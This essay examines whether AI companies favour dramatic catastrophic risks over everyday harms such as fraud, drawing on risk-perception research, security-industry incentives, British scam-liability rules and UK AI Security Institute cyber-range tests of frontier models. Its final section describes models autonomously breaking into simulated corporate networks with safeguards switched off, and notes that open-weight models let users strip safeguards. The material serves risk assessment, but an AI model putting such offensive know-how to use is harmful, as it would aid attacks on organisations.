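There is no proof that AI companies devote more money and staff to catastrophic risk than to ordinary harm. Companies run large enforcement systems, which could mean that ordinary harm already gets more resources, but those systems could also be cheap software that a few people maintain. Companies could settle this by publishing how many safety staff work on each of biological weapons, hacking, fraud and child safety, which would be of little use to criminals.

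## Why do people fear dramatic risks more than common ones?

If safety effort does favour dramatic threats, the way people judge danger may be the cause. Psychologists have studied this since the 1970s, and much of the best-known work came from Decision Research, a small group in Eugene, Oregon. The group began by testing whether people know what others die of.

### Guessing the causes of death

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues arranged 41 causes of death into 106 pairs. They showed the pairs to 111 students and to 77 members of the local League of Women Voters, whom they considered some of the best-informed people in town. Each person said which cause in each pair killed more Americans, and how many times more.

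People usually chose correctly when one cause killed at least twice as many as the other, but they sometimes made large mistakes. Strokes killed 85 percent more people than all accidents, yet only a fifth of the students chose strokes. On average, the students thought accidents killed 25 times as many people as strokes. Most also thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, though asthma killed about 20 times as many.

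Another 74 people estimated the yearly deaths from each cause, after learning the true figure for one of them. The table compares some of their average estimates with the real numbers. The last column comes from a 1979 study in which Combs and Slovic counted articles in two newspapers. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) presents all three sets of figures together.

| Cause | Deaths per year | Average estimate | Size of the error | Articles in the two papers |
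|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floods | 205 | 736 | 3.6 times too high | 4 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 5,582 | 3.4 times too low | 528 |
| Suicide | 24,600 | 4,679 | 5.3 times too low | 56 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 1,476 | 26 times too low | 1 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 7,109 | 29 times too low | 17 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 23,599 | 31 times too low | 71 |

Participants in this research guessed less than a third of the true number of murders, although people often cite it as proof that the public overestimates murder. They underestimated heart disease much more, so by their estimates murder was about a quarter as common as heart disease, when it was about one thirty-ninth as common.

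Two separate errors produced these figures. First, people generally overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. Fear isn't needed to explain this, because anyone unsure about numbers that range from one to over a million will tend to guess somewhere in the middle. The second error suggests that drama affects estimates. People gave higher estimates for floods, tornadoes, fires and homicide than for other causes that were about equally common, and lower ones for diabetes, stroke, asthma and tuberculosis. The students and the League members made almost the same mistakes, so these were not random guesses.

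Drama doesn't explain every case. Lightning is a very dramatic cause of death, but people underestimated how often it kills. They gave high estimates for deaths in pregnancy and childbirth, which Lichtenstein and colleagues thought might reflect the experience of young participants.

Their favoured explanation was *availability*, a mental shortcut that the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman had described a few years earlier. People judge how common something is by how easily they can remember or imagine examples. This often works, since common events come to mind more easily, but it misleads them when an event is memorable for some other reason.

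Explaining the problem to people did not help. Lichtenstein and colleagues showed new participants some of the worst answers from the first experiment and asked for better ones. They told half of the participants how publicity and vividness distort such guesses. About 54 percent of that group's answers were closer to the truth than the original ones, compared with 52 percent of the other group's.

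### What the newspapers covered

The newspapers Combs and Slovic studied were on opposite coasts of the United States but covered deaths in very similar ways. Diseases killed nearly a hundred times as many people as homicide, but homicide got about three times as many articles, and those articles were more than twice as long.

Readers' estimates of how many people died from each cause had a correlation of about 0.70 with the number of deaths the newspapers reported. When the researchers held the true number of deaths constant, the correlation rose to 0.89 for one paper and 0.85 for the other, so the match was not just a result of both reflecting the true numbers. This doesn't prove that newspapers caused the errors because, as Slovic and colleagues pointed out, editors may also print more about the dangers that readers already care about.

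The pattern has lasted. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared deaths from 15 causes in the United States in 2023 with coverage of those causes in the New York Times, the Washington Post and Fox News. Heart disease and cancer caused 56 percent of the deaths but got 7 percent of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism got more than half of it. Coverage was similar across the three outlets despite their different politics. Gardiner and Allan, in *How News Coverage Distorts America’s Leading Causes of Death*, describe another recent study with a similar result.

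In the New York Times, homicide's share of the coverage was 43 times its share of the deaths, and terrorism's was over 18,000 times. The terrorism ratio is less informative than it looks because it depends on so few deaths. Terrorists killed 16 people in the United States that year, and if they had killed 160, the same coverage would have given a ratio of about 1,800. If the count includes articles about attacks abroad, such as the Hamas attack on Israel that October, the ratio also compares foreign news with American deaths.

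Our World in Data doesn't argue that news coverage should match mortality. Nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, so an article about it would be the same tomorrow as today. But even sensible news coverage can be a poor sample for estimating risk. In a 2024 survey, 33 percent of Americans who often followed local crime news were extremely concerned about crime affecting them or their families, compared with 10 percent of those who rarely followed it. Here too, the cause could run the other way, since people who live with more crime have more reason to read about it.

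### Dread and the unknown

People's fears don't depend only on how many deaths they expect. In *Rating the Risks* (1979), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein asked students, members of the League of Women Voters, members of a local club and professional risk experts to rate the riskiness of 30 activities and technologies. The students and League members ranked nuclear power first and the club members ranked it eighth, while the experts considered it much less risky than any of these groups did.

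The experts rated risks so closely in line with deaths per year that they seemed to treat "risk" and "deaths" as the same thing. Lay people's ratings followed deaths only moderately. Their ratings of nuclear power departed from its yearly deaths mainly because of what they thought could happen in a bad year. Almost 40 percent expected more than 10,000 deaths if the next year were disastrous, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000.

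The participants also rated each hazard on nine qualities, such as whether people face it voluntarily, whether they can control it and how much they dread it. The researchers could predict the average risk ratings of the students and the League members almost perfectly from four things: how much people dreaded the hazard, how likely a mishap was to be fatal, and how many deaths they expected in a normal year and in a disastrous one. Individuals' ratings would be harder to predict. None of the nine qualities was related to the experts' risk ratings.

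Many of these qualities go together. For instance, people tend to think they understand and can control the risks they choose to take. Factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few dimensions underlying many related ratings, reduced the nine qualities to two. Slovic's 1987 article *Perception of Risk*, which drew on a larger set of hazards and qualities, made these two dimensions famous. *Dread risk* is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic, deadly and unfair in whom they hurt. *Unknown risk* is high for hazards that seem new, hard to observe, slow to show their effects and poorly understood by science. Dread risk mattered more, and the higher a hazard scored on it, the more people wanted strict regulation.

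### Ignoring the odds

People who judge a risk by availability get its probability wrong, but people can also know the right probability and fail to use it. Sunstein (2002) argues in *Probability Neglect* that when people feel strong emotions, they focus on how bad an outcome would be and pay too little attention to how likely it is. A woman who pays $100 to remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $900 may just be cautious, but if she would also pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of that loss, she is ignoring the odds.

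The psychologists Rottenstreich and Hsee, whose work Sunstein draws on, showed that people nearly ignored probability when the threat was an electric shock, but not when it was losing money. The typical participant would pay $7 to avoid a 1 percent chance of a painful but harmless shock, and only $10 to avoid a 99 percent chance. To avoid the same chances of losing $20, the typical participant would pay $1 and $18.

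In *Terrorism and Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2003) uses the idea to explain why many people worry more about terrorism than about larger everyday risks. He argues that frightened people give probability much less weight than they should, though he doesn't claim they always ignore it. Neglect can also lead to too little fear, as when people treat a small risk as zero even though it adds up over a lifetime.

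For example, the risk of a single car trip can seem too small to justify wearing a seat belt. When Slovic and colleagues wrote, a trip in the United States had about a 1-in-3.5-million chance of ending in a fatal accident. Over 50 years of driving, the chance of dying in a crash was about 1 percent, and the chance of at least one disabling injury was about a third. In a pilot study, people who considered the lifetime figures viewed seat belts more favorably than those who considered a single trip.

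The same arithmetic applies to fraud. Gallup found that 6 percent of American adults lost money to a scam in 2025. If every adult faced that risk independently each year, about 70 percent would lose money at least once in 20 years. The real share is probably lower, because some people are scammed repeatedly. But someone who thinks only about today's suspicious message could easily overlook how likely they are to lose money eventually.

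Vivid examples can help people take common risks seriously. Sunstein observes in *Worst-Case Scenarios* that people are far more likely to protect themselves after being reminded of cases where things went wrong. A bank warning customers about investment fraud might do better to describe one retired couple who lost their savings than to quote the national total.

### Where AI threats would fall

None of these studies covered AI, so placing AI threats on Slovic's two dimensions is an inference. A pandemic that someone started with a model's help would score very high on dread, since it could kill huge numbers of people who never agreed to the risk and could do little to control it. It would also score high on the unknown, because nobody has seen one and scientists disagree about how much models help people start one.

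AI-assisted fraud would score much lower on dread. It rarely kills anyone, its victims lose money one at a time, and most people probably believe they can protect themselves by being careful. Its score on the unknown is harder to guess. Fraud is one of the most familiar crimes, but a phone call in a daughter's cloned voice is new, and the victim can't tell what is happening.

That call also shows that "ordinary harm" is too broad a category for this purpose. In 2025, Americans reported losing less than a hundredth as much to such calls as to AI-linked investment fraud, but the calls are far more frightening to hear about. If availability affects how people think about AI fraud, they will overrate the calls relative to the investment schemes, and a bank or police force could misdirect its effort even if it spent nothing on catastrophic risk. Fake sexual images would probably provoke more dread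 than either, at least among people who can imagine themselves or their children in them.

The best direct evidence suggests that the public worries less about AI catastrophe than about AI's everyday harms. In survey experiments with 10,800 participants, which Hoes and Gilardi published in 2025, people were much more concerned about immediate harms, such as biased decisions, than about threats to human survival. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about the immediate harms.

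There are at least two ways to reconcile this with the older research. People may agree that an AI catastrophe would be dreadful but think it won't happen, which would not be probability neglect. Or they may find it hard to imagine. The geographer Kates, quoted by Slovic and colleagues, found that people who lived on flood plains treated the worst flood they had experienced as roughly the worst possible, and had trouble imagining floods that had never occurred. Availability can therefore make people underrate a disaster that has no precedent, which is the opposite of the bias that critics of AI safety usually have in mind. Films about murderous machines do provide vivid images of a disaster, but they give no evidence about its probability and often show the wrong kind of disaster.

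### Are these fears mistakes?

Slovic and his colleagues noted that tables of deaths leave out things people reasonably care about, including whether those at risk consented, whether the benefits go to the people who bear the danger, and whether thousands could die at once. They did not conclude that experts should overrule the public. Suppose one hazard kills 100 people every year and another has a 1 percent chance each year of killing 10,000. Both would kill an average of 100 people a year. Someone can prefer to prevent the second without making an arithmetic error, though that doesn't settle whether the preference is justified.

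This is a good defence of people's ratings of *risk*, but not of their estimates of *deaths*. The participants who thought accidents killed far more people than strokes were answering a factual question, not expressing a view about consent or fairness, and they got it wrong.

Considerations other than the number of deaths don't always favour focusing on dramatic threats, either. Neither fraud victims nor people shown in fake sexual images consented to the harm, and fraud causes more hardship in poorer households. If safety teams took consent and fairness seriously, they might well move some effort towards ordinary harm.

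### Do experts share the bias?

Nearly all the participants in the death-estimate studies were students or other members of the public, so the results can't show that AI safety researchers make the same mistakes. The experts in *Rating the Risks* didn't seem to respond to dread at all, but they could consult death statistics for most of the 30 hazards. Nobody has comparable statistics for AI-enabled pandemics, so people who assess them must rely much more on judgement.

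Experts who go beyond their data can be badly overconfident. Slovic and colleagues describe a test in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could get before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50 percent chance of containing the answer, but none of the ranges contained it.

Familiarity can also make experts underrate a danger. The Reactor Safety Study, a large American government assessment of nuclear power in 1975, estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths and had about a one in two million chance of happening in a given year. That figure leaves out people who would die of cancer years later, so it isn't a fair test of the public's much higher guesses. But an official review later concluded that the study had understated the uncertainty in its estimates by an unknown amount. An AI developer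 who works with a model every day might similarly come to feel that it is safe.

Another experiment more closely resembles how AI companies list risks. The Oregon group showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might not start and asked what share of failures each reason caused. Some saw a version with several reasons missing. Those people should have added the missing reasons' share to "all other problems", bringing that category to about 47 percent of failures, but they gave it only 14 percent. Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience gave that category about 22 percent, when they should have given it 44 percent.

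Safety frameworks resemble the shortened diagram because they list only a few categories of danger. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies made almost no commitment to look for others. If safety staff are like the mechanics, they will underrate whatever the framework leaves out. That could be fraud or, just as easily, a catastrophe nobody has thought of.

OpenAI's criteria for choosing which capabilities to track also overlap with Slovic's two dimensions, since they favour harms that are severe, new and hard to remedy. They set no minimum probability, which a critic could call a policy of probability neglect. However, OpenAI could also have reached the same short list by carefully estimating expected harm, or because it wanted to look serious about catastrophe.

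The experts Saeri and colleagues consulted provide slightly better evidence. They had to estimate probabilities, so pure probability neglect can't easily explain why they ranked dangerous capabilities and weapons so high. Availability still could, if years of reading and writing about AI disasters had made them easy to imagine and so made them seem more likely.

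## What do companies and officials gain by putting dramatic threats first?

An organisation can favour dramatic threats even if everyone in it judges the risks correctly, because its leaders may gain more, or lose less, by working on a dramatic threat than on an ordinary harm of the same size. A security company that exposes foreign spies may win customers, and a minister who prepared for the attack everybody was warning about may keep the job afterwards.

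### What security companies publish

Much of what officials and academics know about hacking comes from free reports on security companies' websites. In *A tale of two cybers*, Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2020) argue that these reports are mainly advertising. A company can't easily prove that its protection works, so it shows off its skill by analysing an impressive attack, hoping readers will pay for fuller reports or protection.

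From public statements, earlier research and an interview with an analyst at a large firm, they worked out three criteria that decide what gets published:

- The attack is new in some way, for example because it uses a flaw nobody had reported.
- The victim is prominent, which in practice means the kind of organisation that could become a customer.
- The attacker is prominent, above all a rival of the United States, since most of these companies are North American.

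Attacks on civil society, including charities, journalists and activists, tend to rank low on these criteria. The victims have little money and weak defences, so attackers can use cheap, familiar methods.

To see whether companies neglect such attacks, the researchers collected 700 public reports on targeted attacks from 2009 to 2018. Security companies wrote 629 of them, and independent research centres wrote the other 71. Only 82 of the company reports (13 percent) discussed a threat to civil society. It was the main subject of 22 (3.5 percent of all company reports) and a secondary subject of 30, and the other 30 mentioned it only in passing. When companies named a government behind an attack on civil society, it was China, Russia or Iran in 35 of 40 cases. In the independent reports, 11 of 17 such attacks were attributed to other governments, such as Ethiopia's and Mexico's.

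The 13 percent figure doesn't prove neglect by itself, because nobody knows what share of all targeted attacks hit civil society. If the true share were 10 percent, companies would be reporting such attacks too often. The independent centres can't supply the true share either, since many of them exist to protect activists. (Deibert directs one of them, Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto.)

The case studies are more convincing because they compare the reports with known attacks. In one email campaign linked to APT28, a Russian military hacking group, civil society made up 21 percent of the targets, close behind governments at 24 percent. In another it made up 36 percent. Yet only 15 of 57 company reports on the group mentioned civil society, and only two made it a priority. In a second case, a hacker spent about $1,000 on attacking Tibetan activists. No company reported on this hacker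 until the hacker's methods had become more sophisticated.

Maschmeyer and colleagues have good evidence that published reports favor new threats and threats to paying customers, though they acknowledge that their data can't establish the cause. But states carry out many of the attacks on civil society, so the study doesn't show that companies report too much about states and too little about criminals. In one of its examples, a state carried out a sophisticated attack on a Saudi dissident in Canada, infecting his phone with spyware that its maker sells only to governments. Researchers at Citizen Lab exposed the attack. The study covered only targeted attacks, so it left out mass scams.

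AI companies have some of the same reasons to publish dramatic cases, even though they don't mainly sell protection from hackers. Anthropic titled its account of the Chinese espionage campaign with the words "first reported". Such a case also advertises the model, because customers may conclude that a model able to do most of a hacking team's work could do much of theirs. But AI companies also publish cases of romance scams and fake recruiters, which are neither new nor flattering. A company could check itself for bias by comparing the cases it publishes with all the accounts it bans.

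### Who pays for the harm

Suppose a fraudster uses a chatbot to take $500 from a pensioner. The loss falls on the pensioner, and perhaps partly on a bank, while the chatbot's developer loses no money and earns a few cents. The developer's reputation doesn't suffer either, because usually nobody learns which model wrote the messages. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality, and companies tend to spend too little on preventing such costs.

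Investigators would try much harder to trace a catastrophe than a scam. If they traced it to a particular model, the developer could face ruinous lawsuits, lose its customers or have to close. A company that cared only about its own survival would therefore have a good reason to work on preventing biological attacks before scams.

Self-interest alone wouldn't lead a developer to do enough to prevent catastrophes, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. If a developer worth $500 billion contributed to a disaster that cost $5 trillion, it would bear at most a tenth of the cost. But it bears almost none of the cost of ordinary fraud, so self-interest would still tilt its effort towards preventing catastrophes.

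### What happened when British banks had to pay

If costs drive effort, a company that has to pay for fraud should work harder to prevent it, even if its staff see the risk as before. Britain has tried this with banks and other payment firms. Since October 2024 they have had to reimburse most people whom a scammer tricks into sending money to another British account, up to £85,000 per claim. The sender's bank and the recipient's bank each pay half. Banks can refuse claims from customers who were not careful enough, and payments abroad or to cryptocurrency exchanges aren't covered.

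The rule changed some firms' incentives more than others'. Many large banks had already signed a voluntary code, and in 2023 they reimbursed 68 percent of such losses, compared with 17 percent at firms outside the code. These banks were already reimbursing their own customers, but hardly any firm had previously paid when a scammer used one of its accounts to receive stolen money.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, found that the value of authorised push payment (APP) scams, in which the victim approves the transfer, fell by about 21 percent from its 2023 level, or £73 million a year. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut that rate by 52 to 94 percent. Among the five that had received the least, the largest cut was 23 percent, and some firms made no cut at all.

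Interviews support this. One firm outside the code said its chief executive had led a review of fraud controls because of the new liability, which it called "the main driver behind the investment". It built new detection models and began holding risky payments, and its losses were about half what it had forecast. Banks in the code more often said the rule had sped up work they were already planning.

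This is fairly strong evidence that moving liability changes where firms put their effort, but weaker evidence about how much fraud it prevents. The rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group. Firms with unusually high fraud rates would probably have improved somewhat anyway, either because a more normal year tends to follow a bad one or because they had the most room to improve. The results also cover only the first year and leave out many investment scams because victims can take more than a year to report them.

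Some of the fraud may also have moved to payments into foreign accounts, which the rule doesn't cover. Losses from these scams rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Frontier Economics put the firms' extra costs at £44–56 million a year, which leaves a net benefit of £17–29 million. If the rule caused the whole rise in foreign payments, and if slow-to-report scams fell as much as the others, the net effect is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. The true benefit could be larger, since fraud might have grown without the rule.

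The regulator had also tried publicity. In October 2023 it began publishing figures on how well the largest banking groups handled these scams. Firms used the figures to compare themselves with competitors, but few described them as a main reason for acting, and there was no clear sign that customers left the worst performers. This suggests that publishing more about fraud would change an AI company's priorities less than making the company pay for it.

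Liability only helps, however, if the company that pays can prevent the harm. A bank can see a transfer and stop it, but a developer sees only a conversation, which often looks harmless, and sees nothing if the criminal has downloaded the model. If developers had to share in fraud losses, they might find better ways to detect scammers, or they might refuse many honest requests and treat the remaining losses as a cost of doing business.

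The British rule also left out companies much closer to the fraud than AI developers are. About 69 percent of these scams start on online platforms and account for 30 percent of the money lost, but the platforms don't have to share the cost. The PSR, the payments regulator, has said technology and telecoms firms should do their part, and planned to publish data at the end of 2026 on which platforms scammers use.

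### Avoiding blame

Officials can lose their jobs when fraud or a catastrophe happens, even though they don't pay for the damage themselves. *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (Weaver, 1986) argues that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about getting credit for popular ones, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains.

The way ministers are credited and blamed can favour dramatic threats. A minister who cuts fraud by 5 percent will get little thanks, because the people who would have been scammed don't know it. If fraud rises by 5 percent, voters can blame banks, telephone companies, the police or the victims themselves. But if a minister cuts the budget for biological security and an attack follows a year later, an inquiry will show that the minister approved the cut.

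But blame avoidance can also lead officials to neglect a catastrophe. Precautions cost money now, and a minister who spends heavily on a disaster that never comes may get blamed for the waste. Weaver lists keeping an issue off the agenda and passing the buck among politicians' strategies, and both are easy when a threat may not arrive until after the next election. The theory therefore makes a clear prediction only once a warning is public, because officials can then no longer claim that nobody saw the danger coming. If they are acting to avoid blame, a publicized warning should increase effort much more than a confidential one with the same evidence.

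Officials may also exaggerate a danger they privately consider small. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) describe an official who believes that a waste spill is harmless but keeps quiet in case the public later decides otherwise. They call this buying "reputational insurance". The official gives up possible credit for being right early in return for protection from accusations of being soft on pollution.

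### How an alarm can feed itself

When many people protect themselves this way, their statements persuade others. In what Kuran and Sunstein call an *availability cascade*, people express a belief, which makes it come to mind more easily and seem more plausible, so more people express it. Some join because they know little about the subject and reasonably assume that others know more. Others have doubts but want to avoid disapproval. As the doubters fall silent, anyone still undecided hears fewer reasons for doubt.

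Their main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, beside a dump containing 21,000 tons of chemical waste. In 1978, after local newspapers reported that residents feared for their health, a resident, Lois Gibbs, organised protests that drew national attention. The state health commissioner declared an emergency while the governor was fighting a close election. Scientists who questioned the danger had little influence, and critics accused doubters of a cover-up. In May 1980 residents held two federal officials hostage, and the next day President Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families.

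Later that year Congress passed the Superfund law on abandoned waste sites, with $1.6 billion to spend over five years. By 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion. In Kuran and Sunstein's account, later studies found no abnormal pattern of illness among the residents, and nobody has proved that the site ever posed a significant risk.

They don't think cascades are always harmful. A campaign can force a government to deal with a serious problem it has long ignored, and a cascade of reassurance can hide a real danger. So a cascade can explain why people agree without showing that they are wrong.

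Something similar could have happened among AI companies, since nearly all their safety frameworks list hacking and biological or chemical weapons. A company with little evidence of its own might have copied the others because they seemed to know more, or because leaving out biological weapons would have looked careless. But companies could also have ended up with the same list by each studying the evidence carefully. Evidence that a company's staff privately doubted a category but adopted it anyway would point to a cascade.

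Any such cascade would probably be confined to a particular group, which Kuran and Sunstein call a local cascade. The public worries more about AI's everyday harms than about extinction, so politicians who want to protect their reputations might do better to promise action on deepfakes.

### A precedent in environmental policy

Nobody has systematically compared expert rankings of AI risks with what companies and governments spend on each. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made this kind of comparison for its own work in *Unfinished Business* (1987). About 75 of its managers and experts spent nine months ranking 31 environmental problems, separately for cancer, other health risks, damage to ecosystems, and what they called welfare effects, such as damage to buildings and poor visibility.

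*Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency* (Morgenstern, 1987) compared the study's results with the agency's effort and with opinion polls. Morgenstern directed the EPA office that published the study. The table shows some of the problems where risk and effort differed most.

| Problem | Experts' view of the risk | EPA effort | Public concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste sites | Medium or low | High | High |
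| Indoor air pollution | High | Low | Low |
| Global warming | High for ecosystems and welfare, low for health | Low | Low |

Overall, the agency's priorities matched public opinion better than they matched the experts' rankings. Superfund, which grew out of Love Canal, was among the programmes that received high effort for medium or low risks.

This seems only a partial precedent for the complaint about AI safety. The agency neglected indoor air pollution, which resembles an ordinary harm because it is common, undramatic and easy to ignore. But it also neglected global warming, a large, uncertain danger that lay mostly in the future. The waste sites that got the money were visible and local, and there was usually a company to blame. If AI policy followed the same pattern, it would neglect some ordinary harms and some catastrophic risks in favour of whatever had last caused a scandal.

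The mismatch was also partly due to the law. The EPA had to carry out nine major laws, many with detailed goals and deadlines, and Morgenstern complained that nobody accepted "we were working on something more important" as an excuse for missing one. GAO, Congress's auditor, likewise concluded that these laws left the agency little flexibility to set priorities by risk. Officials therefore had to follow the priorities even if they disagreed with them. The same could happen at AI companies now that California and the European Union require them to assess particular dangers.

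The mismatch did not prove that the EPA was spending its money badly. The experts had ranked the risks that remained after existing controls, so a problem could rank low because the agency was already controlling it. Morgenstern gave industrial water pollution as an example, but he thought the risks from waste sites were low even without much past effort. The experts also ignored the cost of reducing each risk, and they filled large gaps in the data with their own judgement.

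He still suspected that money should move towards the neglected problems, because the first steps against a large problem are usually the cheapest. EPA's *Reducing Risk* (1990), in which the agency's outside scientific advisers reviewed the study, recommended that the agency put its effort where it could reduce risk the most. This amounts to ranking problems by how much risk additional effort would remove, rather than by their size.

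### Do companies work on what only they can fix?

A more favourable explanation for why AI companies put catastrophic risks first is that few others can reduce them. Banks can hold suspicious payments, telephone companies can block calls, and police can arrest scammers. British payment firms reduced scam losses without help from AI developers. But if a model can teach a novice to make a biological weapon, its developer is one of the few organisations that can test for this before release. A company that wanted to prevent as much harm as possible might therefore leave most fraud prevention to the banks.

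The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't fit every case. Developers are not the only defence against biological weapons, since companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their customers and governments can control dangerous materials. Developers are also unusually well placed to prevent some ordinary harms. A bank can do nothing about a fake picture of a schoolchild, but a company whose product makes fake sexual images or clones voices can block those uses in the product itself.

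These cases offer a way to tell the two explanations apart. A company that works on whatever only it can fix should put a lot of effort into fake images and cloned voices made with its own products, even when nobody is suing it or writing about it. It should also leave threats that others handle better to them, however much publicity those threats bring. A company that mainly wants to protect itself would do the opposite. Outsiders would need staff numbers and budgets to check, because both kinds of company would say publicly that others are better placed to deal with the problems they leave alone.

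A change in the law would provide another test. If a government made developers share the losses from scams run through their services, a company that was already doing everything worthwhile would have little left to improve. A large fall in scams soon afterwards, like the one at some British payment firms, would suggest that the company could have done more earlier. Researchers would have to check that the scammers had not switched to another company's model.

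Changes in a company's priorities could also be evidence of its motives. A company that works on what only it can fix should move staff when another organisation takes over part of the work, not just in response to a lawsuit or a hearing. Internal records would show the order of events, but companies rarely publish them.

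## Do more capable models remove the difference between low-skill and advanced attackers?

Most records of AI misuse describe models that are now out of date. The 832 accounts in Anthropic's study come from roughly the year to March 2026, and the FBI's figures stop at the end of 2025. If a cheap model can now do what only a government's experts once could, an ordinary criminal can become a dramatic threat without learning new skills, and past harm is a poor guide to what such people will do next.

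In their April 2026 *Open Letter to Businesses on AI Cyber Threats*, the British ministers Kendall and Jarvis wrote that the most serious attacks had relied on a small number of highly skilled criminals, and that new models were becoming able to do work that used to need rare expertise. They also wrote that most successful attacks exploit simple weaknesses such as outdated software and weak passwords. Both claims can be true, but the second limits how much the first matters, because if simple attacks already work on most victims, attackers' lack of expertise mainly protected the organisations with good defences.

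For the argument to hold, models must be able to break into well-defended targets, and criminals must be able to get those models and then use them to do things they couldn't do before. The evidence is strongest that models have this ability and weakest that criminals are doing anything new with them.

### Tests on simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures models' hacking ability partly with "cyber ranges", simulated networks that the models try to break into. One range, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it.

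AISI then spent five months building a much harder range called Zero Energy, which represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. A security firm helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's computer security agency, reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models beat it.

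| Model | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | Average of 16 of 32 steps |
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | Finished in 3 of 10 attempts, average of 22 steps |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | Failed every attempt |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs, median cost $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | Succeeded in all 12 runs, median cost $168 |

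GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to complete the cyber range. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the cyber range to remain unbeaten for much longer.

These results are relevant to the value of skill because the models received only an objective and worked out the rest without guidance, including new techniques for problems they met on the way. An unskilled user who could state the objective would have added as much as an expert who gave no further help.

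The test conditions favoured the models. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The network had automatic protection on its computers but no people or AI systems to respond to an attack. A configuration error gave the models better starting access than AISI intended. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds that one set of Windows protections was off and that the software lacked the latest security updates.

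Other differences from a real company could have made Zero Energy easier or harder to attack. It was small and had no cloud services, real users or forgotten old systems. Cloud services might have added defences, but careless users and old systems usually help an attacker. AISI also thinks a bigger budget or a human guide could have improved the results. All 23 successful runs were on the same network, so they show that the models can break into it reliably, but they don't show what share of other networks the models could break into.

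The lack of active defenders is probably the most important condition. Fifteen hours is a long time for an intruder to go unnoticed if somebody is watching, and the NCSC has found that the AI-driven attacks it sees in practice are noisy and easy to detect.

A test on real software and hardware gave a more mixed result. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports that the model solved 39 percent of the company's "Hard" challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved an "Elite" one. Models therefore still seem unable to do some expert work, although the labels are an imperfect measure of difficulty for models, since both did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones.

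Records of misuse go out of date quickly because models are improving so fast. AISI tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can finish with 80 percent reliability, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, which means almost sixfold growth in a year. Newer models have exceeded that projection too.

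None of this shows that the gap between expert and beginner attackers will disappear. Governments can use the same models, and their experts may get more out of them than a beginner can. AISI did not measure how much the models help a human attacker, so we can't tell from its results whether the gap is shrinking. But a hospital has little reason to care about that gap. If a criminal gang can now do what only an intelligence agency could do two years ago, the hospital is in more danger, even if the agency has also improved.

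### How an ability reaches criminals

A new hacking ability tends to spread in stages. A company may first give a model that has it to a few trusted users, then sell the model to the public with safeguards. Some months later, another developer may publish an open-weight model of similar ability, which anyone can download and change.

Anthropic released Mythos Preview to selected defenders first. The model reportedly found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and the restricted release gave defenders a chance to fix such flaws before attackers had anything comparable. But that head start lasts only until competitors catch up. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which it also dates to April 2026, had reached a similar level. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI increasingly sees hacking ability as a by-product of general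 progress in programming and autonomy. If so, companies that improve their models' programming will probably improve their hacking ability too, even without intending to.

AISI's results don't show what a member of the public could do with GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in November. The public model's safeguards should block criminal requests, and OpenAI can monitor and ban users. A criminal would have to get past the safeguards, perhaps repeatedly over many hours, without being banned. The $168 is the price of running the model, and getting a version that will carry out criminal requests may cost much more.

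Open-weight models remove that obstacle. Users can strip out the safeguards and run copies that the developer can't monitor, and the developer can't withdraw the model after release. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two open-weight models from 2026 with older closed ones and found that they performed about as well as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

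They were also cheaper. A long attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with either of two Claude Opus models, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far, so part of the saving came from using a less capable model.

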